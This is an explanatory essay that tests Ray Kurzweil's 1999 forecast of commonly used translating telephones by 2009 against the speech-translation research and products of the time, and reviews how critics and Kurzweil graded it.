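# Kurzweil's 1999 forecast that translating telephones would be in common use by 2009

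## What Kurzweil forecast and how to test it

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 people would commonly talk across languages using a translating telephone, which lets each speaker talk in one language while the listener hears another. Outside critics later counted the forecast as a miss. Kurzweil graded it "essentially correct", his label for forecasts that had not come true by the end of 2009 but that he expected to within a year or two. Much of the disagreement is about what the forecast meant, especially how much use counts as common use.

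Kurzweil had worked on reading machines and speech recognition before he made the forecast. By March 1999, he had founded and sold four companies in 25 years, according to *'Human' machines*, a combined interview and review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor. The first company made a reading machine for blind people. Another of his companies, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, sold speech-recognition programs to doctors and other buyers in the 1980s.

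A translating telephone of the kind engineers could then imagine would need three parts: speech recognition to turn spoken words into text, machine translation to put that text into another language, and speech synthesis to read the translation aloud in an artificial voice. Engineers call this sequence a cascade. A two-way call needs a cascade in each direction, and a mistake in one part is passed on to the next. If the recogniser writes "fifty" when the speaker said "fifteen", even a perfect translator will put the wrong number into Japanese.

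### The wording

The forecast comes from a chapter titled "2009", which Kurzweil wrote in the present tense, as a report from that year. Under "Communication", he describes a telephone technology that translates in both directions, so you talk in English and "your Japanese friend hears you in Japanese", while you hear your friend's Japanese in English. He says it is "commonly used for many language pairs" and calls it "a routine capability of an individual's personal computer", which he says is also the person's phone.

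Two copies of the passage agree. The blogger Rad Geek (2009) transcribes the chapter in *Claim Chowder*, and Kurzweil (2010) quotes the forecast on his own site, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, in order to grade it. Kurzweil grades the closing words about the phone as a separate prediction, although in the book they belong to the same sentence as the "routine capability".

The deadline is fairly clear. The chapter describes 2009, so the end of that year is the latest date that fits the text. Kurzweil says he wrote the book in the mid to late 1990s, which gave the forecast a horizon of somewhat more than a decade. (He later argued that the book's dates stood for decades and not single years.)

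A related forecast appears in the same chapter under "Disabilities". Kurzweil expected deaf people to carry "listening machines" that display speech as text. He added that the machines could give a live translation of a foreign speaker's words, which is why he expected hearing people to use them commonly too. This forecast is about understanding someone speaking nearby. It doesn't require a phone call or translation of a reply, and Kurzweil didn't specify a number of languages. In a third passage, under "The Arts", he forecast that translation software would be widely used for written works. Evidence for one of these forecasts is easily mistaken for evidence for the others. For instance, a website that translates documents is relevant to the forecast about written works but barely relevant to the one about telephones.

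A stronger version of the telephone forecast was also in circulation in 1999. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the device would be "perfected" within ten years, and that the Japanese friend would hear Japanese "in your voice". The chapter contains neither promise. The second may have come from the book's publicity, since a blurb for *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on Skoob, a site for readers, promises translation from "any language", in real time and "in your own voice", by 2010. Kurzweil may also have said something similar in the interview. The test should use the chapter's weaker claim, and it would be unfair to mark the book down because phones in 2009 did not imitate their owners' voices.

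### Four claims to check

The two sentences in the chapter make four claims, and the forecast comes true only if all of them do.

A translating telephone has to translate speech in both directions over a phone. The clearest example is a call between two people in different places, each of whom hears the other's words in his or her own language. Software that translates typed text does not qualify, and neither does a phrasebook program that plays stored sentences in one direction. An app that two people pass back and forth across a table is harder to classify. It translates speech and runs on a phone, and Kurzweil wrote of translating telephone "technology", which might be broad enough to include it. But he made a separate forecast about face-to-face listening, which suggests that he meant this one to be about calls. If so, the app is evidence that much of the technology exists, but not that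 anyone has a translating telephone.

The technology also has to cover many language pairs. A pair is two languages between which a system translates, in one or both directions. A system that translates between any two of *n* languages covers *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, but one that translates only to and from English covers *n* − 1. With five languages, that is ten pairs or four. Kurzweil didn't specify how many pairs count as "many". Four seems too few and several dozen is clearly enough, but the numbers in between are debatable. Since the forecast is about a technology and not a single product, it seems right to add up the pairs that different companies offered.

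The technology must also be in common use. Most phone calls are between people who share a language, so even a very successful translating telephone could carry a tiny share of all calls. A fairer test is whether people who had to talk by phone across a language barrier ordinarily used a machine to translate. Surveys or traffic figures could establish this, but trials, military deployments and download counts could not, because none of them measures what ordinary callers do. Kurzweil also wrote that the technology is in common use for many language pairs, so heavy use for English–Spanish alone would fall short.

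Finally, the function has to be routine on a personal device that is also a phone. It would be enough if an ordinary owner could switch it on, or add it cheaply, without special equipment. The chapter does not specify where the computing happens, so a phone that sends speech to a distant server and plays back the result should pass. Because the sentence describes one machine that serves as both computer and phone, a translator that runs on a soldier's laptop should fail, even though a laptop is a personal computer.

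Kurzweil set no standard for accuracy, price or latency (the delay between a speaker's words and their translation), so a grader has no basis for demanding the quality of a human interpreter. These factors still matter indirectly, because people do not commonly use a phone service that garbles what they say or leaves them waiting through long silences.

### From prototype to common use

Much of the later argument conflates four stages in a technology's life. Kurzweil's chapter helps distinguish them, because he described other technologies of 2009 in words that fit each stage.

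| Stage | What it takes | Kurzweil's wording for another technology in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | Developers can show the device working | Atom-by-atom machines "have been demonstrated" |
| Product on sale | Customers can buy it | Walking machines for paraplegic people "have been introduced" |
| Popular app | Many people acquire it, at least for a while | Wall-hung virtual paintings "have become popular" |
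| Common use | People turn to it as a matter of course | Three-dimensional chips "are commonly used" |

Kurzweil's wording indicates how far along he expected each technology to be in 2009, although it should not be read as strictly as a contract. He described some technologies as still at an early stage, writing that household robots had emerged without being fully accepted and that nanoengineering was not yet practical. For the translating telephone, he used "commonly used" and "routine". He did not use "ubiquitous", his word for computer interfaces that people talk to, and he relied on that difference when he later defended the forecast.

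The difference between a popular app and one in common use is the easiest to miss. A place at the top of an app store's chart shows that many people in one country downloaded a program over a short period, but they may have soon stopped using it. The difference between a prototype and a product is easier to see, and Kurzweil recognizes it. He had been demonstrating a prototype translating telephone since 2008, but he accepts that nobody could buy one as of June 2009.

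### Earlier versions of the idea

Predictions about machine translation had been missing their dates long before Kurzweil's 1999 forecast. *Language*, an article on the Oxford Martin School's site, recounts that in the years before 1966 scholars had been promising automatic translation within a few years. In 1966 a committee under John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed the work for the US National Academy of Sciences and wrote a scathing report. The idea of translating phone calls was in print by 1986, when MIT Press published a book that proposed a telecommunications system with automatic translation for callers, according to the summary on the bookseller Blackwell's site.

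Kurzweil knew the main objection, that good translation requires a program to understand the world a passage refers to. The chronology of computing in his earlier book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), includes this argument in its entry for 1960, in the copy under the name of Kurzweil Technologies, and attributes it to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation.

A year after that book came out, Kurzweil (1991) gave a slower timetable for the translating telephone than the one he would publish in 1999. *Machine Intelligence*, his column for the magazine *Library Journal*, looks back on the history of computing from an imaginary 2020. In this account, developers demonstrate the first effective translating telephones in the late 1990s, with imperfect but usable results. Telephone companies begin to offer them in the first decade of the new century to compete for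 international customers. Quality varies greatly by language pair. English–Japanese works best, some European languages come close, and beyond those performance "fell off dramatically". By 2020 people use translating telephones routinely, but the choice of languages is "still limited", with Chinese and Korean now reasonably good. Nearly everyone also uses the listening machines, which by then are built into eyeglasses and can translate.

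The column is playful in places (it has 2,000 conversational computers installed at Disney World), and it is written as if from 2020, so it doesn't specify the year when use became routine. Even so, Kurzweil became considerably more optimistic about the number of languages at some point in the 1990s. In 1991 he expected a limited selection as late as 2020, but in the 1999 book he expected many language pairs to be in common use by 2009.

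### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's general reason for optimism was what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially and predictably. In his account, each way of building computers improves quickly and then runs into limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s. Those limits create pressure to find a successor, so transistors replaced tubes, integrated circuits replaced transistors, and the overall growth continued. Engineers also use each generation of machines to design the next, which contributes to the growth. He states Moore's law as a doubling of the number of components on a chip every two years, and he treats it as one stage in this longer progression.

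The thesis relies on compound growth. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade. Kurzweil says that computation has grown faster than that, and that its growth is "doubly exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself increases. In the chapter on 2009, he predicts that a $1,000 computer will perform about a trillion calculations per second.

Kurzweil used such curves to time his own inventions, planning each project for the hardware that would exist when he finished it. The chapter doesn't derive the translating telephone forecast step by step, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis all need computing power and memory, and pocket devices in the late 1990s had too little of both. If the curves continued for another ten years or so, pocket devices would have enough.

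This is reasonable as a forecast about hardware, but it does not show that translating telephones would be in common use. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books described the law as Kurzweil's own invention and the book as an extended reflection on Moore's Law, but the difficulty remains even if we accept the law in full. Rothstein (2000), in *Information Technology Symposium*, thought the law's most striking feature was that the rate of change does not depend on any particular invention. The curve can therefore continue past the end of vacuum tubes, but for the same reason we cannot use it to predict when a particular invention will arrive. Kurzweil concedes something close to this when he lists the success of any given project, company or technical standard among the things that remain unpredictable.

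Besides cheap computing, the forecast required at least three things by 2009. The first was a translation method that worked on ordinary conversation, which was Bar-Hillel's worry. Running a poor method on a faster chip mostly speeds up the translations without improving them. The second, if the method learned from examples, was a supply of recordings with transcripts and texts with translations for each of the many language pairs. Computing power helps process this material but does not create it, and some languages had far less of it than others. The third was users who had calls to make across a language barrier and were willing to trust a machine with them.

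## What speech translation could do by the end of 2009

While Kurzweil was writing his forecast, researchers in Germany were building something close to a translating telephone. In a project called Verbmobil, which ran from 1993 to 2000, they developed machine translation from speech in one language to speech in another. Its results are a useful baseline for what was possible when he made the forecast.

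### The state of research when Kurzweil wrote

Verbmobil's first complete system, which the German research minister unveiled in 1995, translated spoken German into spoken English. It had a vocabulary of 1,292 words and handled only conversations about making appointments, according to *Verbmobil*, the project page of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

Bub, Wahlster and Waibel (1997), in *Verbmobil*, reported that a later, larger prototype translated 74.2% of German speakers' turns approximately correctly, a turn being what one person says before the other replies. Professional interpreters graded the translations and passed those that preserved the original information and that a listener could understand. No single translation method got much more than half of the turns right, so the system ran several at once and selected the best output. The test was fairly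 easy, since the conversations were all about appointments and used only the 2,461 words on the system's list. Processing also took 5.7 times as long as the speech, so a ten-second sentence needed nearly a minute.

Waibel (1997), one of the three researchers, wrote that portable translators and telephone translation services would need considerable research "well into the next decade and beyond" before they were fully realized as commercial products. This doesn't rule out a product by 2009, but it is much more cautious than Kurzweil's forecast of common use.

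By 2000 Verbmobil covered German, English and Japanese, and its speech recognisers had vocabularies of about 10,000 German and 6,900 English words. It worked only for a few business subjects, such as appointments and travel planning. Wahlster reported in the project's final book, *Verbmobil*, that more than 80% of translations were approximately correct and that users completed 90% of their dialog tasks.

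The final system also worked by phone. Graham-Rowe (2001), in *Mobile phone translator service unveiled*, described a demonstration in Seattle in August 2001. By then the developers had added Chinese. The user dialled a number on an ordinary mobile phone and the system translated what was said. Wahlster told Graham-Rowe that it was "90 per cent accurate", which probably refers to completed tasks rather than correct translations. Even so, a working prototype of a translating telephone existed eight years before Kurzweil's deadline. It still had to be made to work outside a few subjects and in many more languages, and turned into a product people could buy.

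### One sentence through the cascade

An example from Verbmobil shows how the parts of a cascade depend on each other. A German speaker asks "Geht es bei Ihnen am Montag?", literally "Goes it with you on Monday?"

The recogniser compares the sound with statistical models of how words are pronounced and which words tend to follow one another, and produces several candidate sentences with scores. Another module uses the speaker's pauses and intonation to identify the sentence as a question. The translation module takes the best candidate and produces "Is it possible for you on Monday?", which the synthesiser reads aloud.

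If the recogniser outputs *Mittag* (noon) instead of *Montag*, the result, "Geht es bei Ihnen am Mittag?", is still good German, so nothing in it would cause the translation module to reject it. The listener hears a fluent English question about noon and agrees, and neither person notices the mistake. This example is invented, but mistakes like it were common. The recognisers in Verbmobil's final evaluation had a word error rate of about 25%, and *Automated Metrics for Speech Translation*, which draws on later work on military translators by Condon, Arehart and colleagues, reports that recognition errors usually result in translation errors.

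Errors accumulate quickly when a system recognizes speech and then translates it. Suppose each stage gets 80% of turns right, and that their errors are independent. Then both stages get a turn right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a six-turn conversation has no errors with probability 0.64⁶, or about 7%. If each stage is right 95% of the time, the figures rise to about 90% per turn and 54% for the conversation, so almost half of such conversations would still contain at least one mistake.

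This overstates the practical problem, because people notice some errors and repeat themselves. If 80% of Verbmobil's translations were acceptable, only about a quarter of six-turn conversations would have been free of errors, yet users completed 90% of their tasks. But repeating things takes time, and it doesn't help when nobody notices the error.

### How statistical machine translation chose its output

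The leading research method of the 2000s was statistical machine translation, which chose translations using probabilities that it estimated from existing translated texts. Ney, Och and Vogel (2001), in *The RWTH System for Statistical Translation of Spoken Dialogues*, describe the version in Verbmobil. Given a German sentence *f*, the program searches for the English sentence *e* that maximizes

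Pr(*e*) × Pr(*f* | *e*).

The first term comes from a language model, which estimates how likely *e* is as English. The second comes from a translation model, which estimates how likely the German sentence is as a translation of *e*. The question about Monday can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. "Goes it with you on Monday?" matches the German closely and might get 0.3 from the translation model, but it is poor English and might get only 0.001 from the language model. "Is it possible for you on Monday?" might get 0.1 from the translation model and 0.02 from the language model. The products are 0.0003 and 0.002, so the system chooses the second sentence.

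The program learned from about 58,000 pairs of sentences and had no grammar of either language. It matched groups of up to seven words as well as single words, and matching groups worked well for set expressions. For example, it correctly translated "Es geht um Geld" as "It is about money", although *geht* usually means "goes".

The method had trouble when words that belonged together were far apart. German, for instance, splits some verbs in two. *Annehmen* can mean "accept", but in "Ich nehme Ihren Vorschlag für das Treffen am nächsten Montag gerne an" ("I gladly accept your suggestion for the meeting next Monday"), *nehme* is the second word and *an* is the last. By itself, *nehme* means "take". The two halves are too far apart to fit in one seven-word group, and the language model, which used at most the four previous words, could easily fail to correct the resulting mistake in the English.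 Ney and colleagues attribute some of their system's errors to dependencies of this kind. Japanese, the language in Kurzweil's own example, normally puts the verb at the end of the sentence, so translating it into English requires a lot of reordering.

Informal speech caused further problems because people hesitate, restart sentences and run several questions together. In one recording that Condon and colleagues quote, a speaker asks four questions about a water supply in one stretch, with a false start and several "uh"s. Word counts from tidier text are a poor guide to speech like this. The planners of the military program had hoped to keep conversations to narrow subjects, but found that even a routine checkpoint conversation could change direction when a driver had to explain a sack of money in the trunk.

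Statistical translation handled speech better than other methods did. In Verbmobil's final test, evaluators judged 29% of the statistical method's sentences wrong, compared with 52% to 62% for three other methods. The pairs of speakers could communicate only through the system, so the test is a reasonable stand-in for a translated phone call. Even the 29% error rate came from conversations about subjects that the developers had prepared for.

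### Military translators

Much of the work on two-way speech translation in the following years was for the US military in Iraq. IBM delivered MASTOR, an English-Arabic translator, to the military in 2006. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was also funding several teams, including one from IBM, through a program called TRANSTAC, which aimed for free conversation in both directions. By contrast, phrase-based systems could only turn English into prerecorded Arabic, as Craig Schlenoff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explained in Speech Technology's *Defense Agency Concludes Field Tests for Auto Translators*.

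*Performance Evaluation of Speech Translation Systems* (Weiss, Schlenoff and colleagues, 2008) describes NIST's July 2007 test of five TRANSTAC systems. Ten Marines and ten Iraqi Arabic speakers acted out scenarios such as a vehicle checkpoint, with ten minutes for each conversation. Half sat at a table in a quiet room, and the other half worked outdoors, where the Marines carried the laptops in backpacks. Most of the Iraqis also spoke English, so indoors they wore headphones that played white noise whenever someone spoke English, to keep them from answering the Marine without waiting for the translation.

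The published scores come from a separate part of the evaluation, in which the systems processed recorded speech. Bilingual judges counted how many of the important words in each utterance the systems conveyed. *Odds of Successful Transfer of Low-level Concepts* (Sanders, Bronsart and colleagues, 2008) gives the results as odds, the number of words conveyed for each error. It converts odds into the share of words conveyed with the formula 1 − 1/(odds + 1).

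| Direction | Median odds, January 2007 | Median odds, July 2007 | July odds as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Iraqi Arabic | 1.55 | 4.32 | about 81% |
| Iraqi Arabic to English | 2.46 | 3.15 | about 76% |

This was fast progress for six months, especially for translation into Arabic. But if each important word has an 81% chance of being conveyed, a sentence with five of them will convey all five only about 35% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure was probably higher. The measure also gives every word equal weight. Sanders and colleagues point out that a system could turn "there are now landmines" into "there are no landmines" and still score well, although they found no clear case of this in the data.

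The recordings were probably easier to translate than ordinary talk in some ways. According to Condon and colleagues, the evaluators preferred utterances of five to 15 words and tried to minimize false starts and pauses. But people who use a translation device soon learn to speak in short, clear sentences, so the selected utterances may not have been far from real use.

Processing speed was no longer a serious obstacle. Even the slowest system kept up with normal speech on a Windows laptop, whereas Verbmobil's 1997 prototype had taken almost six times as long as the speaker. Kurzweil's reasoning about hardware held up well on this point. The remaining errors came mostly from methods and data.

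Military use was also limited. Waibel said in the 2010 announcement *Researchers produce first Iraqi-to-English speech-to-speech translation app* that the technology had never been fully deployed in Iraq.

### What people could buy

Two products reached smartphones between June and October 2009, and Kurzweil later cited both in defence of his forecast. The first, introduced in June by Sakhr, a company specializing in Arabic language software, was an app that translated speech between English and Arabic. The phone sent the speech to a remote server for translation. Sakhr's chief executive told Computerworld that the app came close to having "a perfectly fluent translator with you in your pocket". An independent analyst, who had not tried the app, said that a system doing "very well" would transcribe a single language with 70% to 80% accuracy.

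Ordinary phone owners could not get the two-way version. Popular Science's *Speech Recognition iPhone App Translates Arabic On the Fly* (2009) described it as a product for military and security customers, "not you". Sakhr sold students and travelers a different app, Arabic Language Buddy, which translated typed or spoken English into Arabic but did not translate the reply. According to Speech Technology's *Arabic Voice Translator Debuts for iPhone*, it cost $9.99 for the first 30 days, then $49.99 a month for academic users and $149.99 for everyone else.

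Jibbigo, which Waibel's company released in October 2009, was much closer to a consumer translator. It translated between Spanish and English in both directions, had a vocabulary of about 40,000 words, and ran on the phone without a network connection. The paper *Jibbigo*, by Eck, Lane and colleagues, lists the app's 2010 price as $24.99. Two-way translation required a recent phone, however. On models older than the iPhone 3GS, the app translated in only one direction, according to Digital Trends' *Jibbigo iPhone App Can Translate English and Spanish*.

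Neither product translated phone calls. A Jibbigo user spoke a sentence or two into an iPhone, which then played the translation aloud, according to *How Do You Say...?*, the launch notice from Waibel's university, Carnegie Mellon. Sakhr's app worked in much the same way. Gizmodo's *Remarkable Speech-to-Speech Voice Translator Coming to iPhone and Blackberry* describes a user holding a button, saying a phrase and hearing it in the other language. Both apps used the phone as a pocket computer for two people standing next to each other. Verbmobil's 2001 dial-in service was closer to a translating telephone in this respect, although it was a research system, not a product.

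There is little evidence on how many people used these apps. Jibbigo's Japanese–English version reached the top of the iPhone chart in Japan, but it did not come out until 2010.

### Counting the language pairs

At the end of 2009, the two companies together covered two language pairs, English–Spanish and English–Arabic, and only the first was available to the public in both directions. *Mobile Phone as Translator*, a November 2009 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, confirms that Jibbigo's other pairs were still in development.

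Even after its range expanded in 2010, Jibbigo covered only five languages: English, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic. The company sold only four of the ten possible pairs, all of which included English, so a Spanish speaker and a Japanese speaker could not use it to talk to each other. A developer could connect two of the pairs by translating from Spanish to English and then from English to Japanese, but this would add a third stage where errors could occur. If each stage were right 80% of the time, only about 51% of turns would be translated correctly.

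### Everett's assessment and the state of the four claims

In *Undoing Babylon*, a 2009 essay on what would change everything, the linguist Daniel Everett wrote that cross-cultural communication for the masses needed translation techniques that "exceed our current capabilities". He thought the main difficulty was that no formal model of language could yet account for context and culture. But he expected many people then alive to see a revolution in automatic translation.

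Everett's standard was demanding and included idiomatic translation into almost any language. Kurzweil promised less in his chapter, so Everett's judgment does not settle whether the forecast came true. It is still useful evidence, because Everett was enthusiastic about the technology yet did not think it was ready for general use.

The table applies the four claims in Kurzweil's forecast to the situation on 31 December 2009.

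| Claim | Verdict | Closest thing available |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way speech translation over a phone | Unmet | Research prototypes, including Kurzweil's own |
| Many language pairs | Unmet | Two pairs across Sakhr and Jibbigo |
| Common use | Unmet | Early sales of face-to-face apps |
| Routine on a personal device that is also a phone | Unmet for calls | Jibbigo on the iPhone 3GS |

A more generous grader could count face-to-face apps as translating telephone technology. The first claim would then be met for Spanish and English, and arguably so would the fourth, since an iPhone 3GS owner could add the function for about $25. The other two claims would still fail, because two language pairs are not many, even if a few smaller products would raise the count, and an app on sale for about two months had not had time to become the usual way of talking across a language barrier.

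## How graders scored the forecast and how Kurzweil replied

None of the critics who singled out the translating telephone around 2009 thought the forecast had come true. Other graders scored long lists of Kurzweil's forecasts and judged anywhere from 7% to 94% of them correct. These overall scores are a poor guide to this forecast because most don't show how the grader judged it.

### Verdicts on the translating telephone

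In December 2008, with a year still to go, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky posted a list of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 in *Disappointment in the Future*, with the comment that "right now it's not looking good". The list included both the translating telephone and the listening machines that translate. Yudkowsky's main complaint was about "burdensome details", since every added detail is another way for a forecast to fail. Kurzweil could have forecast only that speech translation would improve a lot, and he would have been right. Instead he added common use, many language pairs and a routine function on a personal device. (The list left out the language pairs, so its readers were judging an easier forecast than the one in the book.)

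The critic Nader Elhefnawy was harsher in early 2009, counting translation software in phones among Kurzweil's errors. Elhefnawy looked for technologies that had become good and cheap enough to spread widely, which excluded buggy prototypes and luxuries. Elhefnawy accepted that a fair assessment had to wait until the end of the year and that some of the forecasts might be only slightly late, but thought that translating phone calls was much further away. Both verdicts came before Jibbigo went on sale, so they are closer to interim assessments than final ones.

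In January 2010, after the forecast year had ended, Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future, listed seven of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 that seemed to be wrong, including the translating telephone. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, describes Anissimov in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) as an apparent admirer of Kurzweil who thought that futurists should be accountable for their statements.

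Rennie's own criticism was mostly about how Kurzweil defended himself. He thought it fair to allow some latitude on dates, but found it hard to reconcile Kurzweil's complaints about "myopic" readings with his "lawyerly defenses", which depended on exact wording. This reasonably describes Kurzweil's defence of the translating telephone forecast, in which he read the date loosely but insisted on the precise meaning of "commonly used", both to his advantage.

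### Kurzweil's statements from 2008 to 2012

In June 2008 Kurzweil told an interviewer that his company already had two kinds of translating telephone. One was a phone that photographed printed documents and translated them between seven languages, which is not speech translation. The other was a prototype that recognized speech and spoke the translation aloud, which he expected to ship within one to two years. In October 2010, four months after that period ended, he was still calling it a prototype.

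In his January 2010 reply to Anissimov, Kurzweil relied on other companies' products. According to IEEE Spectrum, he pointed to smartphone apps released at the end of 2009 and conceded that one could quibble about how common their use was.

In his October review, Kurzweil graded the forecast "essentially correct". He argued that he had predicted common use, not ubiquity, and again conceded that "common" was debatable. He expected the technology to become "even more popular" in 2010 and 2011. He also made the stronger claim that by December 2009 translating telephone apps were "among the most popular applications" on BlackBerry, Symbian, iPhone and Android phones, but he gave no figures for this. The December 2009 rankings he cited were for Dragon Dictation, which turns speech into text without translating it. His only chart ranking for a translation app was Jibbigo's in Japan, from 2010.

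Kurzweil was more candid in June 2011, when he was asked about his forecast that spoken-language translation would be common. HuffPost's *Ray Kurzweil on Translation Technology* quotes his reply: "I wouldn't say it's quite common yet even though the application exists."

However, the interviewer had given the forecast's date as 2019. The book also has a translation forecast for that year. The blogger Dan Luu, who later graded many of Kurzweil's forecasts, reproduces Wikipedia's summary of it, which says that translating machines "are of much higher quality, and are routinely used in conversations". The interviewer seems to have attached the later date to the prediction of common use, which was already in the chapter on 2009.

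The mix-up makes Kurzweil's answer harder to interpret. He was talking about a deadline eight years away, so he had little reason to stretch the word "common", which makes his answer more credible. But he may also have had the higher standard of 2019 in mind. He said that it depended on the level of quality and that machines could not yet capture the subtlety of what people say. In the same interview he called speech translation "a mainstream technology" that was adequate for small talk or business discussions. Even so, his answer most naturally means that he didn't think speech translation was in common use in mid-2011.

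Kurzweil next commented in March 2012, when he answered an article by Alex Knapp in Forbes. In his reply, excerpted in *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he wrote that apps which provide a translating telephone "are popular apps today". He also redefined the grade "essentially correct". In October 2010 it had covered forecasts that were "likely to come true in the next year or couple of years", but by 2012 it meant that they had come true in 2010 or 2011. To earn the grade under the newer definition, the translating telephone would have had to come into common use in the six months or so after the 2011 interview, and Kurzweil offered no evidence that it did.

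### A higher grade for the listening machines

In the October 2010 review, Kurzweil graded the forecast about translating listening machines "correct", his grade for forecasts that were entirely correct by the end of 2009. He said the forecast "refers to a 'translating telephone'". His only evidence was Jibbigo, an app that supported five languages and was listed among Gizmodo's best iPhone apps in April 2010. The Gizmodo listing and most of the languages came after the deadline.

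Two pages later he cited Jibbigo again, along with a much longer list of systems, and graded the translating telephone only "essentially correct". If the two forecasts refer to the same thing, they should get the same grade. If they differ, there is some case for grading the listening machines higher, since Jibbigo was an app for people standing next to each other. But Kurzweil also forecast that hearing people would "commonly" use the machines, and he didn't show that they did.

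Kurzweil was stricter about his forecast that deaf people would commonly use listening machines, which he graded "partially correct". He wrote that the technology existed but its maker had not yet targeted deaf customers, so their use of it was not yet "common". In a reply to Newsweek, quoted by the Foresight Institute, he said more bluntly that this forecast "is not true today". By the same standard, the translating telephone forecast would be "partially correct" at best, because the technology existed but was not in common use.

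### Testing the defence

Kurzweil defended his translating telephone forecast by arguing that products existed by the end of 2009, that a popular app counts as common use, that a forecast made by decade can come true slightly late, and that his critics had expected delays of decades or centuries.

Kurzweil's claim that products existed is true, since Jibbigo was on sale by the deadline. But most of the systems he lists were not speech translators on sale by then. These include a prototype from the company Fluential, a "proof-of-concept" from Novauris, a head-mounted NEC display due in late 2010, and Google features for voice search and for translating written text. Besides these and his own prototype, he lists only Sakhr's app, Jibbigo and IBM's translator for the US military.

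A longer list of products wouldn't have been enough to prove the forecast right either. Kurzweil describes his critics as having denied "the existence" of translating telephone technology by 2009, but he had forecast its common use. He knew that a technology could exist long before it was widely used. HuffPost reports that his company had built a translating telephone demo more than two decades before the 2011 interview, and he said there that technologies have been around for 20 years by the time they are revolutionary. On that view, an app launched in October 2009 would be unlikely to have come into common use by December.

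Jibbigo's popularity in Japan doesn't show that translating telephones were in common use. The app reached the top of the chart within days of its launch in Tokyo, which is evidence of curiosity about one language pair rather than regular use. Its success does suggest that demand extended beyond soldiers and researchers. "Common" is also a fairly weak word, since a translating telephone could be common among people who need one and still have a modest number of users. Kurzweil never promised ubiquity, but the forecast fails even by a much lower standard.

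The disagreement may come from how Kurzweil uses the word "common". A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), which reports how volunteers graded the forecasts for 2009, suggested that he applies it to anything commercially available, regardless of cost or prevalence. This fits his grade for the translating telephone but not his grade for the deaf users' machines, where he refused to call the use of speech recognition common even though the software was already on sale.

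**Forecasts made by decade can come true slightly late.** The book describes 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, so it's reasonable to treat the dates as approximate. A 2009 prediction that came true in 2011 would still be much closer to the 2009 chapter than to the 2019 one. Armstrong partly accepted this argument and gave the forecasts a two-year grace period, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of them into a ten-year format.

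However, two years is almost a fifth of the time between the book's publication and the deadline. Kurzweil also says his method is good for predicting timing, and that most inventors fail because they get the timing wrong. Rennie pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that anyone who had taken the book at face value and planned a business around widespread real-time speech translation "could be in trouble".

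A grace period also helps only if the forecast comes true before the period ends. Kurzweil graded himself in October 2010, when he could not yet know whether it would, so his grade depended on a second forecast. By June 2011, with three-quarters of the two years gone, he said that use was not quite common. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, writing around 2020, thought that people had begun to use translation apps in ordinary conversation only within the previous few years. If that is right, the delay was closer to a decade than to two years. A grace period that long would give the forecasts in the 2009 chapter about the same deadline as those in the 2019 chapter.

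**Critics had expected much longer delays.** Kurzweil illustrates this with his bet against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be taken for a human. If a computer first passes in 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil thinks his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor expects it to take centuries longer, if it happens at all. Kurzweil has a point, since his forecast would have been a better guide than Kapor's.

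But a forecaster can be closer than his critics and still be wrong, and Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would win the bet. He also doesn't name anyone who expected translating telephones to take decades or centuries. The specialists' views were fairly close to his. Waibel was thinking of the next decade and beyond, and Everett of the lifetimes of people then alive. Kurzweil's 1991 column gave a slower timetable than his book. The disagreement over this forecast was probably about years or a couple of decades, so a delay of a few years matters more here than in the Kapor example.

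### Why the overall scores differ

Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his few misses and ignored his successes. That is a good reason to grade all of his predictions, but it doesn't make the misses correct. Graders who scored long lists of them reached very different totals.

| Grader | What they graded | Extra time allowed | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 forecasts for 2009 | "A few years" | 102 (94%) |
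| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 forecasts for 2009 | A year or two | 127 (86%) |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | Two years | 42% of assessments |
| Second volunteer group | 171 of the same statements | Two years | 30% of assessments |
| Luu | 59 forecasts for various years | None | 4 (7%) |

Some of the difference comes from how graders divide the text into forecasts. Between January and October, Kurzweil's list grew from 108 to 147 items, and the number he called "partially correct" rose from three to 17. He split the sentence about the translating telephone in two and graded the final clause, that a personal computer also serves as a phone, "correct" because of services such as Skype. Someone who graded the whole sentence as one forecast could record a single failure where Kurzweil recorded two successes. He also used Jibbigo to support two forecasts. A commenter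 on *Assessing Kurzweil* warned about this kind of overlap, noting that someone could make 1,000 forecasts about computer performance in consecutive minutes, nearly all of which would be right or wrong together.

If Kurzweil had graded the translating telephone as wrong, his score would have fallen only from 127 to 126 out of 147, or from 86.4% to 85.7%.

Armstrong's rules were much less favourable to Kurzweil. In a companion post on method, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, he says that nine of the 18 volunteers completed assessments, 531 in all. They took the statements in random order and rated each on a five-point scale from true to false. He told them to assume that the forecasts were about the United States, to decide what words like "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and to give no benefit of the doubt. A forecast also had to be one that someone who believed it in 1999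 could have profited from. A reader in 1999 who learned that translating telephones would be "commonly used" would probably not have pictured an app that two people hold between them, so these rules would make the forecast less likely to be rated true.

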